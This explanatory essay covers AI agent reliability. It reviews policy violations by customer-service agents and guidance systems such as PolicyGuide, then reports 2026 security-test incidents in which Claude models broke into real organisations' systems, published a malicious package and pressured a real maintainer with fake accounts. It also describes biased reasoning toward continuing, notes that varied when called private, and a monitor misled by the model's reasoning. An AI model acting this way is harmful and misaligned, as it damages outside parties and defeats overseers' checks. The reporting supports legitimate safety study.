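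Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the violations. Removing the ambiguous airline tasks raises GPT-5's score by 4.5 points, while disqualifying successes with violations lowers it by 16. Many errors are also unambiguous. In Cao's runs, Mistral-Large-3 concluded that a reservation was ineligible for cancellation and then cancelled it. It also twice offered compensation after accepting a customer's false claim to be a Gold member. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method, although the customer's budget was $1,000.

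*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) examined 13 airline tasks in which the customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Models with similar scores on the ordinary measure behaved very differently under this pressure.

### A second model that keeps the agent's place

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tried to prevent violations by turning each policy into a workflow graph. Each point is a step, such as identifying the customer, looking up a record, making a decision or obtaining consent, and the lines show which steps may come next. GPT-5.4 generated one graph per domain, and the researchers checked each one against its policy.

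A second language model reads the conversation before each of the agent's replies to the customer and moves through the graph from its last saved position. It stops at the first unmet requirement and sends the agent an instruction for the next step. The customer's statement is enough to establish a choice or consent, but a tool must confirm facts such as having insurance. This would prevent the first error in the refund example.

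The table shows the share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent completed in all four attempts. This is stricter than average success, but a company needs its agent to follow the policy every time. The middle column shows results for PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks only the agent's attempts to change a record.

| Domain | No guide | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
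| Airline | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Retail | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

PolicyGuide helped most in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in airline and retail. A telecom support agent must diagnose the fault, tell the customer what to do, and check whether it worked. Many of these steps don't change a record, so PolicyGuard has nothing to check. On airline tasks, checking record changes alone produced most of the gain. The small improvement in retail could be due to chance.

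Both the graph and the second model seem necessary. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.25 without help, 0.33 when it had the graph in its own prompt, and 0.35 when the second model worked from the plain policy. It scored 0.68 with both the second model and the graph. On retail tasks, giving the agent the graph without the second model lowered its score from 0.58 to 0.35.

Kang and colleagues also checked the order of steps in 160 telecom runs per system, using rules that two of them wrote independently and then reconciled. Without a guide, about half the runs ended correctly, but only 17.5% also followed every required step. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% did both.

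The second model adds about $0.40 per conversation to the agent's own cost. In 10 of the 18 telecom runs that still ended wrongly, the second model sent the customer to a human too early. PolicyGuide blocks the agent's first unauthorised change, but it would not block a second attempt made before the customer's next message.

### Fixed steps or discretion

Schabert and Peters tested a stricter form of guidance, in which a server waited for the agent to report on each step of a procedure before releasing the next. They compared this with putting the entire procedure in the agent's prompt. The comparison covers 15,475 runs on 13 procedures, 12 of which are included in the table.

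| Model | Runs using at least half the expected tools, full text | Same, one step at a time | Correct answers from such runs, full text | Same, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% |

Releasing steps one at a time helped the weakest model most, since it often lost track of long procedures. None of the other three became significantly more accurate, and GLM 5 became slightly less accurate. The share of runs that reached the correct answer but skipped most of the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% to at most 0.3%, partly because the server prevents the agent from skipping ahead. This method cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

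The evidence that agents followed the procedures more closely with separate steps depends on a lenient measure. The share of runs that used every expected tool fell with separate steps, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. Neither measure checks whether the agent used the tools correctly.

Results depended heavily on the procedure's structure. In a procedure for detecting falsified web traffic, correct answers backed by the tools rose by an average of 40 points, because agents with the full text had often skipped steps. They fell by 22 points in video classification, where the right path depends on earlier findings and seeing later steps helps. Schabert and Peters report that SOP-Maze, another benchmark of business procedures, also found that a procedure's structure affects how models fail.

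An agent that sees one step at a time can't correct a badly written procedure. In trial runs of a customer-service procedure, the instructions led the agent to escalate cases before checking whether they were already resolved. Success was 14 points lower than when the agent had the full text. The step records showed where the runs went wrong, and after another agent reversed that order, the gap shrank to four points.

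PolicyGuide is less rigid, because its second model has access to the whole graph and can choose a branch, and the agent still writes its own replies. This flexibility seems better suited to customer service, where people change their minds or ask for two things at once. Fixed steps make more sense for a checklist that runs the same way every time, or for a small model that can't keep track of which step it is on.

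Neither study measures how well agents handle situations that the procedure's author never imagined, because their tasks have answers that follow from the written rules. SOP-Bench comes closest by accident, because the barcode-checking tool in its warehouse procedure has a bug. An agent that follows the procedure faithfully therefore gets the wrong result in 41% of cases. Agents with the full text scored higher because they bypassed the tools. They were right about those packages, but the same habit led to the unverified businesses. An agent that reported the faulty tool and asked for help would have avoided both problems, but SOP-Bench gives no credit for that.

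## Security tests whose instructions wrongly said the network was simulated

The customer-service agents worked with simulated customers and test databases, so their mistakes harmed nobody. In security tests in 2026, several Claude models acted on instructions that wrongly described the network as simulated. They were connected to the real internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

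Anthropic, which makes the models, published an assessment of four such incidents in September 2026. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill. In these exercises, an agent must retrieve hidden information, the flag, from a fictional company's computers. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

### What Anthropic told the models

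Anthropic told the model in every prompt that it had no internet access, and the models understood the exercise to be a simulation. The company in the exercise was invented, but a misconfiguration had left the network open to the internet. None of the prompts listed which systems the model could attack, presumably because a closed network would have made a list unnecessary.

| Model | How it turned to real systems | How it explained them | What it did |
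|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Decided to reach its target through a public software repository | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious package that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the exercise shut it down after 24 hours | Targets set up for other competitors | Broke into one outside system, and stopped after recognising a real company |
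| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Found a real company with nearly the same name as the invented one | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read personal information |

Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real, but it made a grounding error by connecting a name in its instructions to the wrong organisation, much as the pool agent might shut the wrong gate.

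A prompt like this resembles a short manual because people write it, the agent reads it before acting, and it describes how the environment behaves. But a manual for a pool heater has many readers, and some of them will notice an error. Anthropic's description applied to one exercise, and the model was the only reader who could have noticed the mistake.

The description also affected what seemed permissible. A wrong heating rate in a manual leaves the water too cold, but a prompt that wrongly describes a network as closed makes every machine the agent can reach seem like a permitted target. Even a clear instruction to attack every reachable machine couldn't have given the agent permission from the companies that owned them.

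### What each clue should have done

An agent can weigh a description of its environment against what it observes in the same way as a player weighs a warning about green squares. In an invented example, an agent starts with three possibilities:

- an ordinary exercise network with no way out (95%)
- the real internet, left open by mistake (4.9%)
- a replica of the whole internet, built for the exercise (0.1%)

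The clues in the table come from Mythos 5's run, but the probabilities are invented. The real internet and a perfect replica would both produce every clue, so only the ordinary network makes any of them surprising. If L is the product of the probabilities in the middle column so far, then

belief in a simulation = (0.95 × L + 0.001) / (0.95 × L + 0.001 + 0.049)

| Clue | Probability on an ordinary exercise network | Belief in either kind of simulation afterwards |
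|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 95% |
| Several public websites respond | 10% | 66% |
| The repository's sign-up page has protection against bots | 20% | 29% |
| A payment company's checkout page works | 20% | 9% |
| Unknown machines install the package | 10% | 3% |

The calculation treats the clues as independent. This makes them look somewhat stronger than they are, because designers who copy one website carefully may copy others too. Even so, the first three clues should have raised serious doubt, and Mythos 5 had seen all three before it published anything.

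Mythos 5 instead imagined a more elaborate simulation. It described what it found as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" and treated the security scanners that installed its package as participants in the exercise. Every clue in the table is equally likely in a perfect replica and on the real internet. The replica was 49 times less likely than a configuration mistake at the start, and no number of such clues changes those odds.

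A model might reasonably start with a higher estimate for the replica, because developers train models largely in simulated environments. If the agent started with 2.5% each for the replica and the open internet, its estimated probability of a simulation would never fall below 50%. Anthropic suggests that training in simulated environments may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure.

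Mythos 5 could recognise the clues that the network was real. Anthropic showed the result of each tool call, without the rest of the run, to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the model clearly judged only 1% that way. At one point it noted that the sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that publishing to the real repository would not be acceptable, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation.

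The internal research model had more reason to think the internet was simulated. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and some of its evidence, such as replies that seemed too fast, did point to a simulation. But its reasoning was also biased toward that conclusion. It treated 31% of the evidence as a sign of a real system, while a separate copy of the model judged 66% of the same evidence that way.

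### Why a small chance of harm was enough to stop

An agent doesn't have to believe that a target is real to have a good reason to leave it alone. Let p be the probability that the target is real, B the value of solving the exercise, and H the harm of attacking a real organisation. Going ahead makes sense only if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

If the harm is 100 times as large as the benefit, p must be below 1/101, or about 1%. The agent in the invented example should therefore leave the target alone from the start, when it is still 95% confident that the network is simulated.

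When Anthropic paused a replay of Mythos 5's run and asked how likely its target was to be real, the model answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, although it had seen no new evidence. More generally, when the model acknowledged some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took this back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

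Asking a person would have taken little effort, but no human took part in the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The Opus 4.6 version tried to stop by using a command for ending the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with an added instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. When the replays started at the point where the target disappeared, the model ended the task within four turns every time. When they started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The instruction seems to work best before the agent has found another way to continue.

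### What Anthropic concluded

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it considered this description too generous. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards interpretations that let them continue, and that they had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm. It was most concerned about Mythos 5.

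Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence of the attacks and no goal beyond solving the exercises. But the models' statements may not be reliable, since Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described them as private notes, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for examining the model's internal activity also gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate investigation.

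### When a correct description isn't enough

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, suggests that correcting the description does not always fix the problem.

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access in July 2026. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that UK AISI didn't tell the agents to avoid using it. These instructions were incomplete, whereas Anthropic's were false. According to Cyber Daily, a configuration error also left the exercises with no apparent solution. The testers had thought it unnecessary to forbid the agents from deceiving people.

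Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic had found no concealment in its own four incidents, but it judged this conduct severely dishonest, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

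In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. In long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary just before the model submitted the code, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.

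After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and outside its task. But the edits didn't lower the attack rate, and the model attacked in every replay even with all 16 edits. The models that ate rotten food in NetHack could also identify their mistake but made it anyway.

The table compares these replays with Anthropic's. The figures for Opus 4.7 include runs in which the model only read pages or data on the real company's site.

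| Replay | What the researchers added | Runs that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | Technical signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
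| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5, UK AISI | 16 edits about the maintainer and the internet | 100% |
| Mythos 5, UK AISI | The same edits and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | 12% (3 of 25) |

Prohibitions worked much better than facts about the target. A fact helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it and acts on that conclusion, which a prohibition states directly. Three attacks in 25 despite an explicit prohibition is still alarming, although the prohibition was in a summary, which a model may treat as less authoritative than a user instruction.

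The plain statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, but the institute's 16 edits didn't. These results seem to conflict, though the position of the added text may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while the institute's edits were in a summary of earlier work, followed by up to 50 turns of new activity. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays when it came last in the model's context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The two organisations also replayed different attacks, so position is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

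Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 misused evidence when asked whether the maintainer was real. It often took a CLAUDE.md file in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers who use coding agents write such files too, so the file was not evidence either way. All the reasoning that the researchers classed as clearly invalid favoured the maintainer being simulated.

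### Newer models, and models that recognise a test

Both organisations then ran many simulated exercises with several models. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system. UK AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Anthropic's test | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
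| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests. Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action and used a second model that tried to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's newer models did worse, with rates rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

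A model that recognises it is being tested can push these figures up or down. If it correctly concludes that its targets are fake, it may attack more freely than it would in real use. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In 89% of the institute's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret.

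A model may behave better than it otherwise would if it suspects researchers are testing its *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of the institute's runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether those models are safer or just better at recognising tests.

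Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. Partway through training Mythos 5, it made a second version that practised on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks where the right response is to give up. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic had removed some early tasks of this kind from the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between model generations, but the scores also come from simulated tests, so the second version may have scored better because it was better at recognising tests.

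Both organisations use other safeguards as well as training. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of tests. But a false description can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's reasoning misled it into treating the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but kept the instructions, actions and results, the same monitor flagged about 50%.
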